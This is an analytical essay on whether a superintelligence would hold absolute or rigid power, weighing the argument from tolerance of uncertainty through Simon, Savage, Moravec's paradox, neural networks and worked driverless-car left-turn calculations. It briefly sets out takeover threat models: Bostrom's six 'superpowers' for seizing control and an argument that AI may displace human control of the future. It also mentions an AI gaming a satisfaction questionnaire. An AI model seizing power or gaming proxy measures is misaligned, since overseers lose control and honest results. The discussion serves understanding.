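# Whether superintelligence would have absolute and rigid power: the argument from tasks that require tolerance of uncertainty

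## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Writers on the subject often imagine that such a system would hold nearly unlimited power and use it without error or hesitation. Some sceptics doubt this. They point out that a pocket calculator never makes the mistakes in long division that most people often make, yet those same people can drive past a broken traffic light where a stranger stands in the road, waving in a way that no rulebook describes. If machines are good at calculating but people are better at coping with situations like this, the sceptics reason, then more powerful machines may turn out to be better calculators and still be far from all-powerful.

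The contrast comes from the kind of work early computers did. Programmers could break that work down into simple operations under rigid rules, and *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet, points out that such work makes poor use of a human brain. Multiplication is not hard in itself, but people did not evolve to do it, so they use vast neural machinery just to move digits around. Much of the dispute is about whether the contrast holds for all machines or only for those of the first few decades.

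### Absolute power and rigid power

The definition of superintelligence above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the sceptics' usual target. He defines it as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters (quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*). Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, gives nearly the same definition. K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that standard definitions of this sort conflate learning with competence, since a system may learn new skills quickly but have few of them so far. The sceptical argument is about competence, because it concerns how well machines perform tasks, however they acquired the skill.

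Absolute power is the ability to bring about any physically possible outcome one wants, whatever others do. Few writers claim that a superintelligence would have that much power, though some come close. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, on "something approaching absolute power". Power is rigid when its holder has fixed goals, fixed methods or unshakeable confidence, and does not adjust to doubt or correction.

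Absolute power and rigid power can each exist without the other, though the popular picture of superintelligence combines them. A ruler might be able to turn any desert into farmland overnight, but ask the nomads living there and drop the plan on learning that they would rather keep the desert. That ruler's power is absolute but not rigid. A car-park barrier is the reverse case. It stays down for an ambulance whose driver has no ticket, however much anyone pleads, but anyone with a few tools can remove it. So a proof that no machine could be all-powerful would not show whether a very powerful machine would ever change course when someone objected.

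Bostrom's own case does not rest on absolute power either. He lists six "superpowers" that might let an AI take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of the reading group, Bostrom means these as relative measures, so an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with such enormous power could still fail often.

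### The premises

The sceptical argument has no canonical text. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Machines excel at exact tasks, meaning tasks whose rules and test of success are fully stated, so that anyone can check an answer.
2. People do better than machines at tasks that require tolerance of uncertainty, which is the ability to act acceptably when facts are missing, ambiguous or changing. Driving is the standard example.
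3. This difference is lasting. Better machines will not remove it.
4. Power over the world depends mostly on tasks that require tolerance of uncertainty.

Therefore a superintelligence would not have absolute power.

This argument fits awkwardly with the meaning of superintelligence. By definition, a superintelligence greatly outperforms people in nearly every cognitive domain, and many of those domains involve coping with uncertainty. If people keep a lasting lead in coping with uncertainty, no machine will ever qualify as a superintelligence, and the question of its power does not arise. A sceptic can accept this and say that superintelligence is impossible. Alternatively, the sceptic can give up the claim of a human lead and argue only that an agent better than people at everything would still often fail, which is a much less reassuring position for people.

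The human lead over computers was already in dispute when driverless cars were rare. In a blog post against the assumption of human superiority, Togelius (2012) argued that computers could drive ordinary cars on and off the road while obeying the traffic rules, which many humans cannot do. He made a similar point about recognising faces, a standard example of effortless human skill. A person recognises a few hundred friends at most, while Facebook's software could tell apart the faces of millions. His claim about driving somewhat overstated what computers could do in 2012. By late 2026, driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers, though they still mishandled roadworks.

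Bostrom's six superpowers are a fair test of the premise about power, and they differ in how soon an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. An intruder into a computer network knows whether the break-in worked, and an engineer can usually test a new device, but someone persuading a population or outmanoeuvring a rival government finds out late, if ever. The word "mostly" in premise 4 therefore matters a good deal, because an agent with a large enough lead in hacking and engineering might need rather little finesse elsewhere. Sceptics reply that success in closed domains is a bad guide to the open world. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that believers in a coming superintelligence drew the wrong lesson from computer chess, since a program can simulate chess perfectly by itself, whereas simulating the world accurately takes a great deal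 of data from the world.

### Mistakes without a standard

A separate argument concerns the idea that a superintelligence would make no mistakes. It is clear what it means for a calculator never to get a long division wrong, because there is one right answer, but much of life is not like that. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen gives the example of buying a product. The buyer cares about sustainability, safety, elegance, price, reliability and other things. It is unclear whether sustainability matters more than safety and, if so, whether it matters three times as much or one and a half times. The criteria may not add up in a simple way either. A machine could examine every product on the market and still not find the correct purchase, because facts about the products don't determine how much each criterion should count.

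Theorists define faultless choice using an idealised agent that always picks the best action given its information, starting beliefs and goals. Bostrom describes one version, an ideal Bayesian agent, which revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. Nobody could build it, but it is a useful standard for judging agents that people can build. Its choices are faultless only relative to the goals someone has given it, so if those goals are vague, "makes no mistakes" does not yet have a definite meaning.

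This argument also causes some trouble for the sceptics. If driving had no standard of correctness, nobody could claim that people drive better than machines, and premise 2 would be as empty as the claim of machine perfection. But driving has a partial standard. Everyone would agree that hitting a cyclist is a mistake, while whether to wave another driver through at a junction is often a matter of taste. It makes sense to speak of fewer mistakes in cases like hitting a cyclist.

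The missing standard may also have little to do with power. An army can occupy a country whether or not there is a correct way to govern it. The argument is stronger against rigid power, particularly against the idea that a superintelligence would be justified in being completely confident in its choices.

### Today's machines, all machines, any agent

Someone who says that uncertainty limits the power of AI may be making any of three claims, which differ in strength and in the evidence that bears on them.

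The weakest version of the claim is about today's machines. Accident rates, error rates and side-by-side trials with human experts settle whether it is true, and the answer can change a year later. It implies nothing about a superintelligence, which is by assumption a much better machine.

The claim about all machines needs a reason why no machine, however its makers build or train it, could cope with uncertainty as well as a person. The calculator is poor support for this claim because its exactness comes from circuits engineers designed for arithmetic, and a mind running on digital hardware need not share it. In the forum discussion *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?* one participant suggests that a digital mind that had to learn arithmetic from patterns might end up with a method as slow and convoluted as the human one. If machines do not have to be exact, it is hard to see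 why they would have to be bad at tasks that require tolerance of uncertainty.

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher who published a critical reply to Bostrom's book in 2016, points out that human brains compute far more than they can communicate, whereas computers can pass on their results about as fast as they produce them. He suspects that emotional intelligence grew out of this bottleneck, because people needed to model one another, and that a machine without the bottleneck might be unable to reproduce emotional intelligence. More generally, he thinks gains in one facet of intelligence may bring losses in another, so that no system could beat people on every facet at once. He offers this as a hypothesis about design. Each machine that does well at a supposedly human task is evidence against the hypothesis for that task, but the failure of today's machines at some other task does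 little to confirm it, since the next machine may succeed.

The strongest claim covers any agent, whether human, artificial or alien. The relevant evidence comes from mathematics, physics and the record of forecasting, and Lawrence's best-known comparison, with machining, also concerns this claim. In machining, the "tolerance" of a part is the amount by which its dimensions may depart from the design. (This sense is unrelated to tolerating uncertainty.) Engineers long ago began using tools to make better tools, which led to lathes and milling machines more precise than any human hand. That could be called runaway improvement, even a singularity, but physical limits prevent tolerances from becoming infinitely fine. Lawrence expects intelligence to be limited too, since no agent can predict the world with infinite precision. He adds that machinists can define precision, whereas Bostrom never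 defines intelligence, which makes it hard to ask where its limits lie.

The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't show that humans would keep a general lead over machines, since a lathe with finite precision still cuts more precisely than any craftsman. Lawrence concedes this. He agrees with Bostrom that the improvement of machine intelligence will probably level off only far above the human level, and his main doubt is whether the results will be as unimaginable as Bostrom claims. So Lawrence does not hold the version of premise 2 that gives humans a general lead, even though his reply to Bostrom is one of the clearest sources for the conclusion.

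Heylighen, writing in August 2026, comes closer to the whole argument. He grants that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems, writing code and playing chess. Most decisions, he goes on, concern societies, markets, weather, ecosystems and other people, whose future is uncertain however long one thinks about it, and there extra reasoning brings diminishing returns. He concludes that computation alone is unlikely to confer the near-omniscient power that some accounts of AI catastrophe assume. Even this is a claim of rough parity. Heylighen follows the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in saying that highly capable systems may not do substantially better than human experts on many practical tasks, which is a good deal weaker than saying that they will do worse. (He and Lawrence both also reject the picture of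 a superintelligence in the grip of one fixed goal.)

Whether parity follows depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. *The Power of Intelligence* distinguishes two ways headroom can be small. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* considers the second case common. It argues that, with chaotic dynamics and limited data, many problems have no vastly more efficient solution for a greater intellect to find, and that luck or a small asymmetry often lets an ordinary human beat a far stronger machine.

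But even if every agent has limits, those limits may be far above the human level. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* asks readers to imagine an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, working together at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies to direct. Such a system would not know everything, but it would still be far more capable than humanity. Similarly, a Go program does not have to play perfectly to beat every human player, since people cannot play perfectly either.

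The any-agent claim is therefore the best supported of the three and the least comforting. It rules out absolute power with little further argument, because an agent lacks absolute power if even one physically possible outcome is beyond its reach. But the claim gives people no advantage over machines, since it applies to people too.

### Earlier uses of driving

Lawrence and Heylighen argue from prediction and complexity, not from driving. Searches of forum discussions found no earlier argument from human driving skill to a limit on what a superintelligence could do, though several writers come close to this argument. The forum post *Humans can drive cars* describes it as remarkable that people can drive at all, "but only just barely", given that one slip can kill and even mild drunkenness makes driving unsafe. In a 1998 debate on the Extropians mailing list, Finney (1998) asked whether humans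 could understand posthumans. In the same debate, Damien Sullivan, who did not mention cars, doubted that direct links between brains would guarantee "pure sanity and rationality", because even a single brain produces so many slips and contradictions.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses cars to make a claim about timing. He reasons that any machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive, so the difficulty of self-driving sets a lower bound on the difficulty of building such a machine. He cited an estimate of 30 to 50 years from Chris Urmson, a leading developer of autonomous vehicles, to challenge predictions that such intelligence was close. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* uses the same example to argue in the opposite direction from the sceptics. It suggests that human control of a car may soon become a disadvantage and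 a rarity, and that the same may then happen to every other use of human judgement, until AI systems make most decisions and people have lost control of the future.

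## Exact tasks and loosely defined tasks

In the sceptical argument, exact tasks belong to machines and loosely defined tasks belong to people. But a task can be loosely defined in more than one way. The criteria for success may be unspecified, the agent may be unable to see some of the relevant facts, or the outcome may depend on chance or on what other people do. Driving has all of these properties to some degree, but many tasks have only one or two.

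| Task | Test of success | Hidden facts | Chance or other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Stated: each step must follow from earlier ones | None | Neither |
| Chess | Stated: checkmate | None | An opponent |
| Poker | Stated: money won | The other players' cards | Both |
| Weather forecasting | Stated: the weather that follows | Conditions between measuring stations | Chance, for practical purposes |
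| Driving | Partly stated | Whatever is behind the parked van | Both |
| Running a conference | Mostly unstated | What the guests want, who will cancel | Both |

Poker is a difficult case for the sceptic because it shows that uncertainty alone does not make a task loosely defined. Players cannot see one another's cards, the next card is a matter of luck, and opponents bluff. Yet the rules fit on a page or two, the deck always holds the same 52 cards, and anyone can count the winnings. Suppose a player holds two hearts and sees two more among the three cards face up on the table. Nine of the 47 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance that the next card is a heart is 9/47, or about 19%. The chance of at least one heart in the next two cards is 1 − (38/47 × 37/46), or about 35%. A computer can work this out faster than anyone at the table.

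Poker is manageable because everyone knows what the hidden facts could be. The opponent's card is one of 47. There is no such list of what might be behind a parked van, which could be a child, a cyclist or a sofa that has fallen off a lorry.

A conference is harder still, because even someone who knew all the facts might not know what to aim for. *The steering problem*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, considers three ways to get a capable AI to run one. The organisers could write down exactly what makes a conference good, but this may be impossible because the requirements are so many and varied. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it would never do better than they do. Or they could tell it to maximise the guests' satisfaction, which they would have to measure. If they used a short questionnaire, the AI would design the conference to score well on it, and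 a thorough evaluation would be expensive.

Arbital adds that a computer with unlimited processing power would, in a sense, match a person at every precisely stated task, but that it is not clear how to make even this computer as useful as a well-motivated person. Processing power helps with the vast number of possible chess games, and better sensors help with parked vans, but neither establishes what the organisers want. The sceptic's case is strongest for loosely defined tasks like this one. But human organisers don't have a written test either. They ask around, remember last year's complaints and rely on having roughly the same tastes as their guests.

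### Problems that only look exact

Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, argued that there is no real boundary between the two kinds of task. Simon, one of the founders of AI research, called them "well structured" and "ill structured" problems. He thought a formal definition was impossible, but listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
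2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent every move, including moves that are worth considering but not legal.
4. The solver can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves the outside world, the solver's picture of how the world responds is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

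Simon then showed that even the standard examples do not have all six marks. Proving a theorem in formal logic seems to have them, but a good logician may step outside the system and reason about it, or borrow an idea from a different proof. Nobody listed those resources in advance, so the fourth mark is missing. In chess, the best move exists in principle, but no player can calculate it. A program instead picks the move that scores highest on an approximate measure, and the opponent's reply may show that the measure was misleading. Simon concluded that chess is well structured "in the small", while the player considers a single move, and ill structured over a whole game.

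But he also argued that people handle ill-structured problems by turning them into a series of well-structured ones. An architect starts with little more than an instruction to design a house. The architect then thinks of heating, and then of the need to keep the rooms at 70°F when it is five below zero outside, which is an ordinary engineering problem. A robot in a real room could do something similar. Its internal picture of the room will always be wrong in places, but it can correct the picture whenever something unexpected happens, so it always faces a well-structured problem, though the problem changes from moment to moment.

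If Simon is right, premise 3 loses its most natural support, the idea that loosely defined tasks need a kind of thinking that machines cannot do. He saw no reason to believe that AI would need a fundamentally new mechanism for these tasks. But his account depends heavily on the right consideration coming to mind. Simon assigned this step to a very large memory that retrieves relevant facts when something in the problem prompts it, and he acknowledged that the programs of his day had nothing much like such a memory.

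### Small worlds and stable worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), reached a similar view from the theory of rational choice. In his theory, a decision consists of acts, possible states of the world, and a consequence for each act in each state. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away.

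With some invented numbers, this becomes an exact problem. Suppose each egg in the finished omelette is worth one point, washing a saucer costs half a point, and the egg is rotten with probability *p*. Breaking it into the bowl gives six points if it is good and none if it is rotten, or 6(1 − *p*) on average. Using the saucer gives 5.5 − *p* on average, and throwing the egg away gives 5. So the cook should use the bowl if *p* is below 10%, use the saucer if *p* is between 10% and 50%, and throw the egg away if *p* is above 50%.

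The method works because the problem is tiny. Savage contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require people to choose a single plan for their whole lives that covers every possible event, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He thought people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to define a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one where there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them.

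People manage in the large world by reasoning within small, simplified ones. The cook, for example, ignores the chance that the stove will explode. Savage could not say how to choose what to ignore, and he suspected that no complete and precise principles for it exist. People make this choice without being able to say how, so the lack of stated principles is not a reason to think that machines cannot make it. A sceptic therefore needs more than Savage's point to show that a machine that calculates perfectly inside a small world still needs someone to pick that world.

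In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a book excerpt published in Behavioral Scientist, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer explains his "stable-world principle", which is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. When the future may not resemble the past, he recommends simple rules. A poker deck is stable in this sense because its cards stay the same from year to year, whereas influenza viruses change.

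His best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Google's engineers built a model from 45 search queries, chosen from 50 million. The model was fitted to data in which flu came in winter, so it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. The engineers expanded it to about 160 search variables, but its estimates were then too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut it down in 2015.

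In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, compared Google's estimates with a very simple rule, which predicts that this week's share will equal the latest official figure, from the week before. Over more than eight years, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google by 0.38, when the true share averaged about 1.8%. The health authorities later revised many of their figures, which could have made the rule look more accurate than it was. But when the researchers used the figures as first published, the rule was still more accurate, with an average error of 0.27 points against Google's 0.42.

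They explain the result by splitting a model's error into parts. For squared errors, the usual form is:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the model's average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much its predictions would change if it had been trained on a different sample of past data. A model with many adjustable parts can have low bias but high variance, because it picks up accidents of the data along with real patterns. The flu rule has no adjustable parts, so its variance is zero. If its bias is modest, it can beat a much more sophisticated model.

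The comparison is a fair warning about complex models, but it is weaker evidence for simplicity than it seems. Google's model did not use last week's official figure, which was the most useful number available. When the team put that figure into a regression, a standard statistical method with two adjustable numbers, it did about as well as the simple rule, and slightly better on the figures as first published. More importantly for the sceptical argument, "repeat last week's number" is itself an algorithm, and about the easiest one a computer could run. It may have come from studying how people cope with change, but people have no advantage in using it. They may, however, have a sense of when to trust the latest figure and when to trust the long record, which is much the same skill as choosing a small world.

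### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that computers could play draughts or do intelligence tests like an adult, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them, in Moravec's words, "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This became known as Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives some examples. In 1873 William Shanks finished calculating π by hand to 707 digits, which had taken him several years, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University could play chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for picking up the pieces. Moravec estimated that the average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a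 million times worse at perceiving and moving about in the world.

His explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are bad at it in absolute terms. They didn't notice this before computers arrived only because they had nothing better to compare themselves with.

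Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this captures something important but is inadequate, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds the condition that being better at the skill must have brought a large reproductive advantage. He also argues that evolution cannot have encoded the skills directly in the brain. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and describing them would take about 100 terabytes, whereas the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Evolution could shape the brain's layout and how it learns, but each person has to learn the rest.

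A more basic objection is that nobody has ever tested the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan argues that it comes from the tasks researchers choose to talk about. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find these uninteresting and set them aside. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the two kinds of difficulty look like opposites. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, since there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. He points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until a breakthrough around 2012.

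Narayanan's objection works well against using the paradox to forecast what AI will do next. It's less effective against the observation itself, because the gap between playing chess and picking up a chess piece was real, whatever made people interested in it. Erdil used the paradox to forecast that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late.

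Moravec's paradox is a poor fit for the sceptical argument. Moving a chess piece to another square is an exact task, since the result is easy to check, no information is hidden, and nothing resists the move. It was hard for robots because seeing and grasping are hard. Some of the apparent human skill at loosely defined tasks was therefore skill at perception and movement, both of which driving requires. Moravec also did not expect the human lead to last. He expected computer hardware to match the brain in less than fifty years and robots that reason like people to follow.

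### A rule for every case

The contrast between exact machines and adaptable people did fit machines whose behaviour programmers write by hand very well. The programmer imagines the situations the program will face and writes a condition and an action for each, such as "if the light is red, stop". The running program checks these conditions against its current situation and carries out the action that matches. It has no sensible action to take if nothing matches, and it does something absurd if a condition matches by accident.

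Alan Turing (1950) used traffic lights to show why the list of rules never ends. One rule is to stop at red and another is to go at green, but a fault might make both lights show at once. The programmer can add a rule to stop in that case, as the safest choice. But stopping may cause a further problem, for instance if the fault lasts all afternoon and traffic backs up. The number of possible situations also grows too fast for anyone to write a rule for each. With only 30 yes-or-no facts about a junction (is it wet, is there a cyclist, is someone waving), there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion.

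Expert systems, programs containing the knowledge of human specialists, had this weakness. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) called them "brittle", meaning hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind. Mycin, one of the most famous, recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections rather well, but if a user entered that the patient was dead, it printed "unrecognized response". Moravec remarked that a medical program of this type might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, since it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Adding everyday knowledge was not a simple fix, because each new fact could interact with all the others.

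Turing agreed that no set of rules can cover everything a person should do, but he rejected some people's conclusion that humans therefore cannot be machines. He thought it confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction that someone can consciously follow, like stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour is a regularity in how a body works, like squeaking when pinched. People may be governed entirely by laws of behaviour without having a rule of conduct for every occasion. Likewise, a computer's circuits follow exact laws at every step, but the computer need not contain an instruction for what to do at a broken traffic light.

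### What learning changed

Turing suggested that engineers might program something like a child's mind and then teach it, instead of programming an adult mind. Moravec later described how this might work for a kitchen robot. A simple robot would have the instructions "do step A, then B, then C", and if it kept banging its elbow on a cupboard while chopping beef, the owner would have to move it or ask the manufacturer for a new program. A learning robot would have several versions of each step, such as chopping with the right hand or with the left, and a number for each that sets how strongly the robot prefers it. Each bang lowers the number for the right hand, until the robot chops with its left hand without any programmer having known about the cupboard.

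Modern neural networks take this a lot further. A network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training. Engineers start with random weights and give the network an example. They compare its output with the right answer, and an automatic procedure shifts each weight slightly to make the right answer more probable. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

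The output of such a network is usually a set of probabilities. Suppose it has to identify a pale object lying in the road. Its last layer gives each possible answer a score, say 2 for a plastic bag, 1 for a rock and 0 for an animal. It then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives 67% for the bag, 24% for the rock and 9% for the animal. The network needs no special method for ambiguous objects, because it gives every object an answer of this form. The software that steers the car can slow down because the object might be a rock, even though a bag is more likely.

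Hand-written programs could also use probabilities. In the 1980s, robots in Moravec's own laboratory drew probabilistic maps of their surroundings. But someone had to decide in advance what the probabilities would be about and which evidence should change them. A network learns much of this from examples, including distinctions that nobody could have put into words. Similarly, Heylighen argues that most human values are implicit, so people cannot state them fully enough to program them, yet language models absorb many of them from the text that people write. A model that has read thousands of complaints about bad conferences has at least a rough idea of what guests dislike, even though no one has written a test for this.

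Learning has its own weaknesses. The network's probabilities always add up to 100% over the answers on its list, so if the pale object is really a roll of carpet, the network will still divide the full 100% between bag, rock and animal, and it may give one of them a very high probability. In Savage's terms, it is confined to a small world that doesn't contain carpets. Language models are less confined, because their lists contain fragments of words, which can combine to describe nearly anything. But they can also give high probabilities to wrong answers in situations unlike those in their training.

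Networks can also be worse than a pocket calculator at exact arithmetic, which machines are known for doing well. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 100 single-digit multiplications, followed by many additions. If a network gets each small multiplication right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and go uncorrected, it will get all 100 right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9%, the figure rises to about 90%, which is still far less reliable than a calculator. People avoid such errors by using a calculator, and a language model with access to tools can similarly write a short program, run it and copy out the answer.

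### What remains of premises 1 and 3

Premise 1, that machines excel at exact tasks, is true of a computer running a correct program for a task that has a fast method. It is not true of every machine, since a neural network without tools can fail at long multiplication, or of every exact task. Suppose hundreds of wedding guests must be seated at a fixed number of tables so that no two enemies sit together. Anyone can check a seating plan quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. AI as Normal Technology notes that computer scientists have identified thousands of such "NP-complete" problems and have strong mathematical reasons to expect that these problems will always be hard for AI.

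Premise 3, that humans will keep their lead on loosely defined tasks, has lost more support. The best argument for it was that every case needs a rule and nobody can write all the rules. That was true of hand-written programs, but a trained network does not need a rule for every case. The evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox, even if it is correct, is a reason to expect machines to catch up slowly at perception and movement, not to expect that they never will. Hidden facts and unstable environments are difficult for people too.

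The sceptic's best remaining argument is that loosely defined tasks have no stated test of success. AI as Normal Technology suggests that AI may struggle with legal reasoning because it can't get immediate feedback on millions of legal arguments, as a chess program can on millions of games. That could keep machines behind people for a long time on tasks where good feedback is slow or expensive. It isn't clear that it would keep them behind permanently, since human lawyers learn from far fewer than a million arguments, with no better feedback. People have an advantage that machines can't take away, because their own wishes often set the standard. But this makes them the judges of the work, not necessarily the best at doing it. For example, the guests at a conference decide whether it was any good, and they could prefer one organised by a machine.

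## Driving as the test case

### A forecast about left turns

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane considered which work computers would take over and which would stay with people. They arranged tasks by how easily anyone could write rules for them. Arithmetic was at one end. Deciding on a mortgage was near it, because a credit score predicts fairly well whether a borrower will repay, and a lender can turn the score into a rule. Driving was at the other end. Their example was a left turn across oncoming traffic, and they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate" what a driver does. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quoted that sentence to show how fast the field had moved.

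The columnist John Naughton, in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, quotes a longer passage that gives Levy and Murnane's reasons. A driver making a turn sees and hears oncoming cars, traffic lights, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman, and has to estimate where each object is, how big it is and whether it is dangerous. Levy and Murnane thought that putting this knowledge into software was "at present" enormously difficult, except in highly structured situations. Their claim was about the machines of 2004, but other people remembered it as a claim about the future. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *The Second Machine Age*, called the book by far the best research on its subject when it came out, and took it to mean that driving would remain a human task for the foreseeable future.

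In October 2010 Google announced that it had made several Toyota Priuses drive themselves. According to the *New Yorker* article that Naughton draws on, Google's founders had first asked the engineers for 100,000 miles on public roads, which took less than a year. They then chose ten routes of 100 miles each around the San Francisco Bay Area, and disqualified any trip on which the person behind the wheel took over or touched the brakes. Completing these took another year and a half. The cars were still far from ready. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, thought that a car left to itself could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake, and rain was a problem because the lasers bounced off shiny surfaces. But one night, on a dark country road, a car slowed down for a deer on the shoulder that its passengers had not yet noticed.

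Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would discover the full set of rules. They did not foresee that engineers could do without those rules by training software on examples and giving it a general method for weighing risks. Frey and Osborne made the opposite mistake. They expected computers to take over truck driving soon, but *RoboTruckers* (2021), a draft book chapter on automation in trucking, describes test runs years later that still had human backup drivers on board.

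### How a driverless car decides

A driverless car's software repeats the same steps many times a second. It uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to estimate what is around the car and where, predicts what each road user might do next, and picks a path. Companies divide up this work differently, and some train one network to do most of it, but all of them must handle uncertainty at each stage.

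No sensor is exact. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left. Its lidar puts an oncoming car 98 metres away, give or take half a metre, and its camera puts the same car 102 metres away, give or take 2 metres. ("Give or take" here means one standard deviation, so the true value is within that distance about two-thirds of the time.) If the two errors are independent, the best estimate is an average in which each reading has a weight of 1 divided by the square of its error. The lidar's weight is 1/0.5² = 4 and the camera's is 1/2² = 0.25, so the estimate is:

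(4 × 98 + 0.25 × 102) / 4.25 ≈ 98.2 metres

The error of this estimate is 1/√4.25, or about 0.49 metres. That is slightly smaller than the error of the lidar alone, so even a poor second sensor helps a little.

At 14 metres per second, or about 31 miles per hour, the oncoming car will arrive in about 7 seconds. An error of half a metre in its position changes the arrival time by less than a twentieth of a second. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the other driver, who may brake, speed up or turn off. The software therefore predicts several futures for each road user and gives each one a probability.

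Nathaniel Fairfield, an engineer at Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, says in Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* that left turns without a green arrow are among the trickiest things in driving, because "understanding people is hard". A car may have to edge forward to signal for a gap without committing to the turn, and the other drivers may not cooperate. Waymo's engineers take junctions that their cars have met on real roads and vary them in simulation, changing the lanes, the number and speed of the vehicles, and how aggressive the other drivers are. At the time of the interview, Waymo was simulating 10 million miles a day.

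To choose a path, the software compares expected costs:

expected cost of a path = sum, over all predicted futures, of (probability of the future × cost of the path in that future)

Collisions, delay, hard braking and breaking the rules of the road all count against a driving plan, and somebody has to decide how bad each is compared with the others.

### The left turn in numbers

Suppose the car turning left needs 5 seconds to clear the junction, and the oncoming car should arrive in 7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 second. If arrival times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), they collide only if the oncoming car is at least two standard deviations early, which has a probability of about 2.3%. Suppose also that the penalty is 1 point for a short wait and 10,000 for a collision. The expected penalty for going is then 0.023 × 10,000, or about 230 points, so the car waits.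 If the next car is 9 seconds away, it would have to be at least four standard deviations early, which has a probability of about 0.003%. The expected penalty for going is then about 0.3 points, so the car goes.

With these values, the car should go whenever the risk is below 1 in 10,000. When the uncertainty is 1 second, that requires a gap of at least about 8.7 seconds. Changing the uncertainty can matter as much as changing the gap.

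| Expected arrival | Uncertainty | Risk of collision | Expected cost of going | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 1 second | 2.3% | 230 points | Wait |
| 9 seconds | 1 second | 0.003% | 0.3 points | Go |
| 7 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.003% | 0.3 points | Go |
| 9 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.4% | 38 points | Wait |

If the software can predict the other driver twice as precisely, a gap of 7 seconds becomes as safe as a gap of 9 seconds was before. But if the software underestimates its uncertainty, putting it at 1 second when it is really 1.5, the car will take about 120 times the risk it has calculated. A car can cope well with not knowing when the other driver will arrive, as long as it estimates its uncertainty well.

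The bell curve also makes extreme behaviour look rarer than it may be. Suppose that one driver in a thousand accelerates hard to beat the lights, and half of them arrive within 5 seconds. This adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk. The expected loss from turning in front of a car 9 seconds away rises from 0.3 points to about 5, so the turning car should wait after all. The decision now depends almost entirely on what one driver in a thousand does, which nobody can estimate without watching a great many drivers.

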